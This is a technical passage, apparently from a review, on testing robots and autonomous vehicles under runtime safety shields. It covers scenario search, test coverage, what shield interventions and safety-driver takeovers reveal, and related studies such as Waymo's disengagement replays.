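For all these methods, engineers first have to decide what the search can vary. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and leaves more of the scenario design to language models. One model reads a description of the robot, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and writes four test scenarios. A different model criticises them, and the first revises them. The simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot often fails, crashes or leaves its task unfinished, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it reads summaries of recent scenarios and writes different ones.

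Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. They compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed the task in about 80% of the random runs. It did worse and had more collisions in the language models' scenarios. It had particular trouble with dense clusters of obstacles near its starting point. When boxed in, it either kept trying to escape until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside.

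The language models usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random generators varied both numbers. A random generator that always used the maximum might have produced equally hard scenarios, so the comparison does not show that the language models targeted the robot's particular weaknesses. The language models also sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. Hodge and colleagues did not compare their system with adaptive stress testing, a genetic algorithm or a method like GUARD, so it is too early to say that language models have replaced these.

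Other recent work has improved the simulations themselves. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes OpenSBT, an open-source search tool that researchers tested with the car-parts maker DENSO on automatic emergency braking. Extensions add simulated faults and combine several simulators. A failure that appears in several simulators is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them.

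### From simulation to hardware

Testers could combine these methods with a shield in a loop:

1. They search in simulation with the shield off, so that each run shows what the controller would do by itself. They set aside accidents that no controller could have avoided.
2. They group similar failures and rank the groups by likelihood and severity.
3. They replay the highest-ranked failures in simulation with the shield on. If the shield fails too, they repair it before going further.
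4. They repeat the remaining cases on hardware with the shield on and set to act early.
5. They use the measurements to correct the simulator and adjust the shield's margin, then search again.

The last step could solve the problem of the wet floor. Suppose the team first sets the shield to brake when the robot is 16 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The simulator, which assumes a dry floor, predicts that 12 m would be enough, but measurements show that the robot needs 14.5 m. The team could then reduce the distance to perhaps 15 m and see more of the controller's behaviour. If it had relied on the simulator and used 12 m, the robot would have crashed. Measurements may also show that a team needs to increase the margin.

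Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this loop in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, but with a human pilot instead of a shield. They tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone, focusing on moments when the drone changed flight mode or a person took control. Their program, SaFUZZ, varied the commands, their timing and conditions such as wind and GPS errors. It ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, and 77 failed.

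SaFUZZ grouped similar failures and selected the most typical and the most unusual test from each group. It then ran more tests similar to these to find the cause. This produced a list of 11 distinct problems, three of which were false alarms. The drone's developers had found only one of the eight real problems in 18 months of ordinary development, despite hundreds of real flights.

The team tried to reproduce six of the problems with a real drone and succeeded with four. In one flight, the drone ignored the pilot's attempt to take control during take-off. In the simulations, this happened every time the command came within the first second and never when it came after five seconds. Such a fault is especially dangerous in a test because it disables the safeguard the testers rely on. In another flight, the drone switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it.

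The two problems that did not reappear both involved a geofence. In the simulator, the drone ignored a pilot's command after reaching the fence, but the real drone obeyed. However, the real fence often triggered earlier than expected. This matters for step 3 of a shielded test because a shield that enforces a geofence may behave differently in the simulator and in flight.

The main studies have tested different parts of the loop:

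| Study | Automated search in simulation | Physical test | Protection in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues | Yes | No | – |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Yes | Suggested | – |
| Tu and colleagues | Yes | No | – |
| Hodge and colleagues | Yes | Planned | – |
| Chambers and colleagues | Yes | Repeated six of the problems found | Human pilot |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Yes | Flew the controller in orbit | Shield, with its performance still to be analysed |
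| Singletary and colleagues | No, people chose the attacks | Flew 14 test points | Shield, safety trips and pilots |

None of these studies reports the whole loop of finding failures by automated search, testing them physically with a shield, and setting a new margin based on the results. Chambers and colleagues did not try to reproduce one fault, in which the drone failed to switch off its motors after landing in a manually stabilised mode, because landing that way could have caused a crash. A shield could make such a test possible only if its backup could land the drone safely and did not depend on the faulty software.

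## Test coverage and adequacy with a shield in place

Once a team has moved its tests from simulation to hardware, it has to decide when it has tested enough. Coverage is $n/N$, where $N$ is the number of conditions, states or behaviours in a set the testers choose, and $n is the number of those the tests have exercised. Tests are adequate if they are enough to support a stated claim, such as "this robot fails in fewer than 1% of deliveries".

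### Coverage without adequacy

Suppose a delivery robot has to work on four kinds of floor in five kinds of light, which makes 20 conditions. One run in each gives 100% coverage. But 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence, even if the robot will meet all 20 conditions equally often. Fifteen runs in each condition without a failure would lower this bound to about 1%, while coverage would stay at 100%.

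The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as the range of input conditions in which testers understand the system. It estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, adversaries and teammates can easily combine into billions or trillions of conditions, so full coverage is realistic only for a coarse list like the robot's 20. The guidebook distinguishes this from code coverage, the share of a program's source code that runs during a test. Code coverage means very little for a neural network, because the same few lines of code process every image and a single image could run them all.

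The comparison of driving tests by Tu and colleagues shows how far coverage and useful knowledge can diverge. They count a condition as covered if a method labels it "pass" or "fail" rather than "unknown":

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cup F|}{|\Theta|},$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions, and $P$ and $F$ are those labelled as passes and failures. One method, three-way testing, aims to include every combination of values for any three parameters. It covered 92.4% of the conditions but identified only 22.5% of the failing ones. GUARD covered 94.3%, hardly more, and identified 59%.

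A team can raise GUARD's coverage without running more tests by lowering the confidence required for a label. If the required confidence is only 50%, coverage is always 100%, because either a pass or a failure is always at least 50% likely.

### What a shield adds and what it removes

With a shield in place, a team can start tests from dangerous conditions. For example, the team can send a robot towards a wall at full speed on a wet floor, provided that the shield accounts for the longer braking distance.

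A correcting shield also lets a run continue after a mistake. Suppose a course has ten obstacles, and the controller makes a dangerous mistake at one in five of them. If every mistake ends the run, the robot meets an average of about 4.5 obstacles per run and reaches the tenth in only 13% of runs. With a shield that corrects each mistake, the robot meets all ten in every run.

But the shield keeps the tested controller out of every state beyond the point of intervention. At 10 m/s, the robot in the earlier example can still stop if it brakes 12 m from the wall. If a cautious team sets the shield to act at 20 m, the controller never drives at that speed between 20 m and 12 m, so an 8 m band of safe states goes untested. The team can't tell whether the controller would have braked by itself at 15 m, for example, or not at all.

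A log of only the robot's positions can miss this gap. After the shield acts at 20 m, the robot rolls 2 m during the delay, brakes over the next 10 m and stops 8 m from the wall. It has crossed the whole band, but under the shield's command and mostly at a lower speed. To find the gap, testers have to record the robot's speed and which controller was in command.

The size of the band can also be misleading. Suppose the shield adds 8 m to the stopping distance at every speed $v$, and the team is interested in speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 40 m. On a chart of distance against speed, the safe states occupy an area of

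$$\int_0^{10} \left(40 - 0.2v - 0.1v^2\right) dv \approx 357.$$

The untested band has an area of $8 \times 10 = 80$, or about 22% of this. The loss matters more than its size suggests because the band contains all the boundary states, where the controller's next action determines whether the robot can still stop.

ASTM recommends safety margins so that a shield acts in time, but it also recommends setting the trigger threshold to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. A false alarm rate that is acceptable in service may be too high for testing. If a delivery robot brakes 8 m early, a customer may not care, but a tester loses the part of the run that matters most.

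### Permissiveness and time in command

A shield is permissive if it seldom intervenes when no harm would have followed. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) designed shields to be permissive. Each shield contains a simple control formula that the team verified as safe. If the neural network's command differs from the formula's by more than a threshold, the shield uses the formula's command instead.

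To choose the threshold, Shi and colleagues ran simulations and searched for the value that minimised

$$\log(V+1) - \frac{N}{I+1},$$

where $V$ is the number of safety violations, $I$ the number of interventions, and $N$ the number of necessary interventions, those that prevented a violation. The first term penalises violations, and the second rewards a shield whose interventions are mostly necessary.

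The shields were tested on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter and a line of four cars, with 1,000 runs of each. Without a shield, the networks broke a safety rule in an average of 79 runs per system. Neither the new shields nor those from an earlier method allowed any violations, but the new ones intervened 313 times on average and the earlier ones 473 times. When the thresholds were chosen at random, the shields intervened 642 times and still allowed 117 violations, more than the networks committed with no shield.

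The shield in this design compares commands rather than states, so it can block a command for being unusual even when the machine is far from danger. Testers exploring edge cases might then never see how an unfamiliar manoeuvre would have turned out, and they cannot detect this drawback from the number of interventions.

Another measure is time in command, the share of a run in which the tested controller's own actions reach the machine. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to maximise it. At each step, this network chooses whether the tested controller or the backup controls the machine. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it chooses the tested controller, and a penalty if the machine enters an unsafe state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. For a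 system with $n$ states, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}.$$

The rewards in a run add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty outweighs this total even after discounting, so the best strategy never accepts a violation if a safe strategy exists. But a trained network may fall short of the best strategy, so the team also had to test the network.

Miller and colleagues compared their switch with a baseline that predicts which states the tested controller could soon reach and hands over to the backup if any of them is unacceptable. In each of five simulated scenarios, a vehicle or group of vehicles followed a leader:

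| Scenario | Time in command, learned switch | Time in command, baseline | Average distance with the learned switch, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% | 37% closer |
| Vehicle following another in circles | 56.6% | 7.4% | 79% farther |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% | 11% farther |
| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% | 40% closer |
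| Four vehicles following a leader in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% | 32% closer |

Neither method caused a violation in 100 random trials of each scenario, which rules out only violation rates above about 3% per scenario. The learned switch gave the tested controller more time in three scenarios and less in two.

More time in command did not always bring the vehicles closer together. When one vehicle followed another in circles, the learned switch gave the tested controller over seven times as much time in command, yet the follower stayed much farther from the leader. In the formation, the tested controller had less time in command, but the vehicles flew closer together. Time in command is therefore a poor measure of how close a test comes to danger. If the robot starts 100 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a shield that acts at 20 m leaves the controller in command for 8 of the 8.8 seconds before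 braking becomes necessary, or 91% of the time, but those 8 seconds include none of the boundary states.

Miller and colleagues also show that an ordinary switching shield can be much too strict. In their example, the tested controller moves a machine from state A to state B and back, forever. The machine is safe while this continues, but the backup would cause an accident if it took over in B. A shield that allows only states from which the backup can recover will never permit the move to B, so the tested controller spends no time in control, although it could safely have been in control throughout.

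The learned switch can avoid this problem by allowing the move. But it then depends on the tested controller to get safely out of B, which is the kind of behaviour a test is supposed to check. The team would therefore have to recheck the switch whenever developers retrained the controller, which an ordinary shield does not require.

### Three ways to count coverage

A coverage figure for a shielded test may count the conditions the testers presented, the states the controller reached under its own command, or the shield rules the runs triggered. These three figures can differ widely within one test campaign.

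Suppose a team tests the robot at five speeds in each of its 20 combinations of floor and light, making 100 runs. The team wants to study the last 10 m before the robot must brake on a dry floor. Dividing this distance into 1 m steps gives 50 combinations of speed and distance. The shield acts 8 m early and has four rules: keep away from walls, keep away from people, obey the speed limit and stay inside the test hall. The robot never tries to exceed the speed limit, but it triggers the other three rules.

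| What the team counts | Size of the set | Number exercised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions presented | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| States reached under the controller's own command | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Shield rules triggered | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The team could truthfully report 100% coverage, even though the controller reached only 20% of the states the team wanted to study. If the shield acted 2 m early instead of 8 m, the controller could reach 80% of them. But that shield would act at 14 m, too late for the wet floor in the earlier example, so the team could use the smaller margin only on floors with better grip.

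The number of rules triggered is useful for checking the shield, but it reflects only the hazards that engineers wrote into the rules. If the robot turns so sharply that a parcel falls off, the count does not change, because the shield has no rule about parcels. The team could trigger all four rules and report 100% coverage even if the robot dropped a parcel in every run.

A shield's rules may omit a hazard because nobody thought of it or because it is hard to express as a rule. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) notes that a safety filter can enforce only the constraints that engineers can express in a form it can evaluate. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work on shields concentrated on collisions, road boundaries and the feasibility of individual manoeuvres. A car could satisfy all these rules and still make a choice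 that prevents it from reaching its next checkpoint or forces it through a restricted area.

A hazard can also go uncounted when the shield applies the right rule to the wrong information. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including a safety margin. Because of a hidden pallet, the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, but its outdated map shows more. The shield therefore allows the movement and the log shows no intervention, which Or calls a silent failure. To catch such cases, testers need a record of harm that does not depend on the shield, such as video from the test hall or an inspection of the parcels after each run.

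### The evidence that each claim needs

Whether a test campaign is adequate depends on whether the team wants to claim that the controller is safe with its shield, that the shield works, or that the controller is safe alone.

To show that the controller is safe with its shield, the team has to test the same controller and shield that customers will use. Results with a shield that acts at 20 m do not apply to a product whose shield acts at 12 m. A run in which the shield intervened counts as a success if no harm occurred, including harm that the shield's rules do not cover.

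The runs must also represent ordinary use, which conflicts with the search for edge cases. Suppose a team completes 300 test runs without a failure, half of them on wet floors, which account for only 5% of the robot's use. Only the other 150 runs provide evidence about dry floors, which largely determine the overall failure rate. The upper bound on that rate is about 2%, compared with 1% if the team had tested wet floors in proportion to their use. The extra wet runs do give the team a much better estimate of the risk on wet floors.

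To show that the shield works, a team needs situations that require it to intervene. A script, a human pilot or the tested controller can create them. They should involve every rule, combinations of rules, and conditions in which the shield's model might be wrong. ASTM requires a shield's monitor to support switching from the tested controller to a backup, from one backup to another, and from a backup to the tested controller. A team that ended every run at the first intervention would never test the switch back to the tested controller.

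Intervening early can also hide faults in the shield's timing. At 10 m/s, an extra 8 m gives the robot 0.8 seconds to spare. If a software fault delayed the shield by 0.7 seconds, the robot would still stop before the wall in every run on a dry floor. The fault would cause a collision only after the team moved the threshold to 12 m. The team therefore has to measure when the shield responds as well as whether the robot stops. A shield that never let the robot move would prevent every collision, so the team also needs runs in which a safe controller approaches the limit, to check that the shield doesn't intervene unnecessarily.

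The hardest claim to support is that the controller is safe without its shield. It requires runs that reach their natural end under the controller's command, including in the band that an early shield cuts off. Runs that the shield interrupts need separate statistical treatment. As evidence accumulates, the team can move the shield's threshold from 20 m towards 12 m and observe more of the band. The team can test below 12 m on real hardware only if a collision would be harmless, for example because a foam barrier has replaced the wall. The robot's sensors must register the barrier much as they would a wall, or the team will be testing a different condition.

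### What current standards require

ASTM F3269-21, a standard for unmanned aircraft, deals with shields in detail, but its system-level requirements do not specify how much testing the controller needs or what that testing must cover. In the standard, "coverage" means the region where the shield can protect the aircraft. A designer can calculate this region before the first test, so it does not show which states the tests reached.

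This omission fits the standard's purpose, which is to let developers update the controller after certification with few changes to the approval. That would be difficult if the approval depended on a long test record for one version. The standard therefore mainly supports claims about the shield and the aircraft as a whole, though it does advise designers not to use a shield to compensate for a poor controller. The scope of the previous edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), included "design and test best practices". The current edition relies on "acceptable engineering practices" to verify that a design meets its requirements.

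The Department of Defense's guidebook lists runtime assurance, which includes shields, among 15 methods that can help with test coverage and adequacy. Others include simulation, formal verification and automated searches for failures. The list includes no guidance on how to count a run in which the shield intervened.

Robotics developers could draw on general software testing standards, such as the ISO 29119 family, but Chur and colleagues found it unclear how developers adapt them. Only five papers in their review fell under test activities, the category that includes planning tests and evaluating the results. A team would decide how much testing is enough as part of these activities.

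Tu and colleagues' coverage formula does not address shields either. It records whether each condition is a pass or a failure, and with a shield on, a pass could be due to the controller or the shield. A team could separate the two in simulation by mapping the same conditions with the shield on and with it off. The product depends on the shield in the conditions that pass only when it is on.

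## What an intervention reveals about the system without its shield

A simulator can repeat a run under the same conditions with the shield off, but a physical run happens only once. If the shield intervenes in a physical run, the testers never find out how it would have ended otherwise. The controller might have caused an accident, or it might have corrected itself a moment later. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient leaves a medical study before the researchers learn the outcome.

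### Forty interventions in a thousand runs

Suppose a shielded robot completes 1,000 independent runs without a crash, and its shield intervenes in 40 of them. By the rule of three, the shielded robot crashes in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs, at 95% confidence.

As in the earlier example of 300 runs, the result for the controller alone is much less precise. Any number of the 40 interrupted runs could have ended in a crash, so without its shield the controller would have crashed in anything from 0% to 4% of the 1,000 runs. If $q$ is the share of the 40 runs in which the shield prevented a crash, then

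$$\text{crash rate without the shield} = 0.04\,q,$$

and nothing in the count of interventions gives the value of $q$.

The upper limit of 4% describes only these 1,000 runs. Allowing for sampling error, the controller's crash rate in future runs of the same kind could be as high as about 5.2%, at 95% confidence. More testing reduces the sampling error but doesn't narrow the range. If the shield intervened in 40,000 of a million runs, the range would still be 0% to 4%.

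A shield that corrects the controller and lets it continue may intervene several times in one run. After the first intervention, the robot may be in a situation it would never have reached without the shield, so later interventions in the same run do not count as additional possible crashes. If all 40 interventions had occurred in 12 runs, the upper limit would be 1.2%.

The testers also have to watch each run to its natural end. If they stop recording while the robot is still driving toward a wall, they can't count that run as safe just because the shield hadn't yet intervened.

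### Why standard survival statistics fail

Medical researchers often analyse censored data with the Kaplan–Meier method. It estimates the risk at each moment from the patients still in the study, and assumes that those who left had the same prospects. That assumption is reasonable if patients leave because they move to another city, but not if they are too ill to visit the clinic.

A shield creates the second problem in an extreme form, because it stops the runs that look most likely to end badly. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs lasts ten minutes, and when the shield intervenes, it does so halfway through on average. If the testers discard everything after an intervention, they have 9,800 minutes of driving without a crash. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the crash rate of 3/9,800 per minute, or about 0.31% per run. The true figure could be 4%, which is 13 times as high. The Kaplan–Meier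 estimate of the crash rate would be zero, even if the shield had intervened in 900 of the 1,000 runs.

Some statistical methods correct for this kind of bias by giving more weight to similar cases that stayed in the study. They work only if such cases exist, and a shield that always brakes 20 m from the wall leaves no run in which the robot continued past that point at full speed.

### What uninterrupted runs show

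Könighofer and colleagues point out that a controller acts as if it had no shield as long as it attempts nothing unsafe. A run without an intervention is therefore valid evidence about the controller alone, provided the controller stays fixed during the test and cannot perceive the shield. A controller that learns from shielded runs may change its behaviour, and one that receives a list of permitted actions is reacting to the shield even when the shield doesn't intervene. The shield's calculations may also slightly delay every command, including those it approves, so testers should check that removing the delay makes no difference.

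Each uninterrupted run is valid evidence, but together these runs are a biased sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs took place on a wet floor, and 32 of the 40 interventions happened there. A team that analysed only uninterrupted runs would count 68 successes in 68 wet runs. The robot actually succeeded by itself in 68 of 100, and nobody knows how the other 32 would have ended without the shield.

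The bias also affects measurements other than crashes. If the team plotted how close the robot came to walls using only the runs in which the shield never intervened, even a controller that often steers toward walls would appear to keep a safe distance.

### What the shield leaves in the log

With a post-shield, the log can include the rejected action, which is sometimes enough to determine what would have happened without the shield. If the rejected action was to continue at 10 m/s when the wall was 12.5 m away, the robot would have been too close to stop by the next check and, with no room to swerve, would certainly have crashed. If the shield had rejected the same action at 20 m, the controller would still have had about 0.8 seconds to start braking.

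Testers can therefore recheck the rejected actions using their best model of the robot instead of the shield's cautious one. If six of the 40 would have made a crash unavoidable even under the most optimistic estimate of the robot's braking, the lower limit rises from 0% to 0.6%. If the shield always acted at the last possible moment, every intervention would have prevented a crash, and both limits would be 4%. The earlier a shield acts, the less each intervention reveals about the controller. This argument assumes that the machine's motion is predictable. If gusts of wind can affect it, a rejected action may show only that a crash was possible.

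A pre-shield may leave no rejected action to log. Many learned controllers give every action a score, and the software then deletes the forbidden ones. Testers can record the scores before the deletion and see which action the controller would have chosen. But if the network receives the list of forbidden actions as an input, the scores may depend on the shield. Without usable scores, testers have to treat every run in which the pre-shield removed an action as a possible crash. If it removed at least one action in 700 of the 1,000 runs, the crash rate without the shield could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

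A blended shield, such as the one Singletary and colleagues flew, has no exact moment of intervention. With the robot's settings from the earlier comparison of shields, the backup's share passes 5% about 18 m from the wall and 50% about 13.4 m away. Testers who count from 5% instead of 50% may find more interventions in the same runs, and will place each one almost half a second earlier. The lower threshold is better for putting an upper limit on the crash rate, since even a small correction might have prevented a crash.

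### Shadow mode, paired runs and looser limits

In shadow mode, the shield records when it would have intervened but does not act, so testers see what the controller does next. Suppose the team replaces the wall with a harmless foam barrier and makes another 1,000 runs. The shield would have intervened in 40 of them, and the robot hits the foam in 12 of those 40 and in no others. The crash rate is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The other 28 interventions would have been unnecessary, and the shield would have missed no crashes.

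Hobbs and colleagues contrast their own plan with the Have Raider flights, which used a collision-avoidance system in this way while testing an autonomous wingman. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) describes what appears to be the same project in more detail. The safety pilot could take control of the wingman by touching the flight controls. That project's plan kept the wingman at least 200 feet below the lead aircraft in formation. For rejoining manoeuvres, the crew would enter a 600-foot altitude difference so that small errors would not bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other.

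These precautions made the flights safer but limited what could be learned from the recordings. A safety pilot's takeover censors a run just as a shield's intervention does, although the takeover may come later. The altitude difference also made the collision-avoidance system less likely to activate. Montes adds that the autonomous wingman used the same position data that the collision-avoidance system normally uses, so one error could have affected both.

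Testers can also find the missing outcomes by running each test twice from the same starting conditions, once with the shield and once without it. In a simulator that repeats runs exactly, the two runs are identical until the shield first intervenes. Testers therefore only have to continue the 40 interrupted runs without the shield, because the other 960 would end the same way. Comparing the paired runs can also reveal accidents that the shield causes, such as when it stops a robot suddenly and the robot behind runs into it.

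On hardware, no two runs are exactly alike, so the team has to compare a group of shielded runs with a group of unshielded ones. This takes many runs if crashes are rare. With a crash rate of 1.2%, 100 unshielded runs have about a 30% chance of including no crash.

A team that can't switch the shield off can loosen its limits gradually. Suppose it makes 1,000 runs at each of three settings, with the shield braking 20 m, 16 m and then 13 m from the wall, and the shield intervenes in 40, 22 and 14 runs respectively. The upper limit on the controller's crash rate falls from 4% to 2.2% to 1.4%, ignoring sampling error. In many of the runs that the first setting would have interrupted, the controller evidently braked by itself a little later.

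Könighofer and colleagues describe a similar approach in training, where a shield can relax its limits as the controller improves and tighten them if the controller starts to approach unsafe regions. In a test, the controller has to stay the same at every setting, or the team can't attribute the change in the count to the shield. Each step that loosens the shield also reduces the margin that protects the robot from errors in the shield's model.

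### What would have happened after a safety driver's takeover

Road tests with safety drivers have produced far more censored runs than any test with an automatic shield. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to try to recover the missing outcomes. Their data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel from January 2019 through September 2020.

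The cars had 20 real contacts with vehicles or people, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The team also analysed every disengagement, which Waymo defines as any event that switches off automated driving. The simulation had four steps:

1. The team gave the driving software the car's position and motion just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
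2. It checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If so, it replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, it estimated how severe the contact would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car really did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who does not want to cross. The safety driver takes over and resumes the original speed, so the vehicle behind has no reason to slow down. A replay in which the Waymo car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path might show a collision, but the driver behind would probably have braked.

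The simulations found 27 disengagements that would have led to a contact. In two of the 20 real contacts, the safety driver had taken over and made the outcome less severe, so the team counted these at their simulated severity. This left 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | 14 | 2 |
| Collision with a crossing or turning vehicle | 1 | 14 |
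| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist striking the car | 1 | 2 |
| Collision while a vehicle was reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on collision | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The safety drivers prevented nearly all the collisions with crossing or turning vehicles but could do little when somebody hit the car from behind, so counting only the actual contacts would have made rear-end collisions look like the main problem. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated, including the most severe, in which another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path. In nearly all 47 contacts, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake.

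These results depend heavily on the simulations that ended without a contact. Schwall and colleagues report that this happened in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since 27 did lead to a contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulations wrongly showed no contact for one disengagement in 1,000, they would have missed at least as many contacts as they found. An error rate that high may be unlikely, because only a tiny fraction of the disengagements had anything to do with safety. But when contacts are this rare, even very accurate simulations can miss a large share of them.

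The method may also undercount contacts. The team used its models of human behaviour only when the paths overlapped, so the models could remove a contact but not add one. A distracted driver might have hit the Waymo car in a case the simulation classed as safe, but other drivers might have avoided some of the simulated collisions. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and call the simulations "informative, but not definitive."

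They did avoid another source of bias by replaying each disengagement with the software that was running at the time. The newest version would probably have done better, but its developers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

### Why the number of takeovers is a poor measure

It is much easier to count takeovers than to replay them. From 2014, California required companies to report the disengagements in their road tests every year. According to the California DMV, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the test fleets covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. A campaign group used the reports to compare companies in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026):

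| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

By this measure, Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's and more than 90 times as good as Nuro's. But the figures do not show how many disengagements prevented an accident, or whether the companies drove in equally difficult conditions.

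*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains why the disengagement rate does not measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, or because the ride is uncomfortable. At other times neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and only luck prevents an accident. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and become slower to recognise a problem. A falling rate could therefore mean that the cars have become safer or that their drivers have become less alert.

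Publishing the rate also gives companies an incentive to improve the rate rather than safety. A company could lower it by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues also warn against extending a falling trend to the latest software. An update can make a car worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions would not reflect this until the new version started to fail.

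We also can't infer the missing outcomes from crashes that happened after a takeover. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a study of data from 2014 to 2016 in which only 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. That figure leaves out the crashes that takeovers prevented, and $q$ depends on those. In the same data, only 23% of crashes involved a disengagement.

The definition of a disengagement was unclear. Schwall and colleagues wrote that certain California regulations counted only some safety-relevant disengagements, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. If companies interpreted the rule differently, their disengagement rates were not comparable.

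California stopped requiring disengagement reports in its 2026 regulations because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights," according to the same document. Companies must instead report failures of the automated system that make a test driver take over. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking and immobilised vehicles among the new measures. These events are more specific but still don't show what a car would have done if its driver had not taken over.

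### When to trust a replay

Testers can check how accurate a replay is by starting the simulator in the middle of an uninterrupted run and comparing the result with what really happened. This tests the simulated controller and robot together, but mostly in easy conditions, because the shield has cut short the difficult runs. To test the model of the robot closer to the robot's limits, they can simulate the shield's intervention and compare the simulated braking with the measured braking.

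Staged physical tests can cover more of the difficult conditions. Waymo uses a closed course to check the assumptions in its simulations, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The robot team could recreate some of the 40 interventions in front of the foam barrier and check whether the replays had predicted the outcomes correctly. In the Have Remy missile-evasion tests, engineers made a similar comparison after each flight by replaying the flight data in simulation and looking for differences from their predictions, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests Aboard U.S. Air Force*.

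These checks can also provide a correction. Suppose they show that the simulator reproduces 80% of real crashes but turns 10% of safe endings into crashes. If 12 of the 40 replays end in a crash, the likely number of real crashes, $x$, satisfies

$$0.8x + 0.1(40 - x) = 12,$$

which gives about 11. The correction is only as good as the two error rates, and rates measured in easy runs may be far too low for the 40 difficult ones.

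A replay becomes less reliable the longer it continues. Suppose the shield brakes the real robot at 5 m/s² while the simulated robot keeps going at 10 m/s. They are 2.5 m apart one second after the brakes take effect and 10 m apart after two. The camera recorded the scene only from the real robot's position, so the simulator has to construct more and more of what the controller would have seen. It also has to restore the controller's memory at the moment of intervention. If the controller makes random choices, the testers need repeated replays to estimate how often a crash would follow.

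Other people's reactions are even harder to reconstruct. In the simulations in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the tested car does. This makes the runs easy to repeat, but the other driver can't react by braking or swerving. A model of human reactions replaces this assumption with another. In Waymo's simulated head-on collision, for example, a car was driving on the wrong side of the road at night. The Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was impaired or tired and would not have swerved, but an alert driver might have avoided the collision.

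Testers can deal with such uncertainty by repeating each replay with different assumptions about grip, reaction times and the behaviour of other people. Suppose nine of the 40 replays end in a crash under every plausible set of assumptions, 24 under none, and seven under only some. The controller alone would then have crashed in between 0.9% and 1.6% of the 1,000 runs. If the simulator omits something that matters, such as a wet floor, the true figure could lie outside that range.

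## Controllers that come to depend on their shield

A controller can come to depend on its shield when developers use shielded runs to change the controller. Testing does not have this effect on a fixed controller, which responds to the same situation in the same way however often the shield corrects it. But test teams have good reason to make changes, since they run tests to get new data. The X-62A's developers, for example, updated their agents between flights. A replay can show what a controller would have done without its shield only if the controller has not changed since the run.

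Engineers can create this dependence when tuning a controller by hand. Suppose they raise a delivery robot's cruising speed in small steps and keep each increase that shortens the trip without causing a crash. With the shield on, no increase causes a crash, so they may settle on a speed at which the controller can't stop the robot by itself. A learning algorithm can produce the same dependence over millions of steps.

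### Credit for the wrong action

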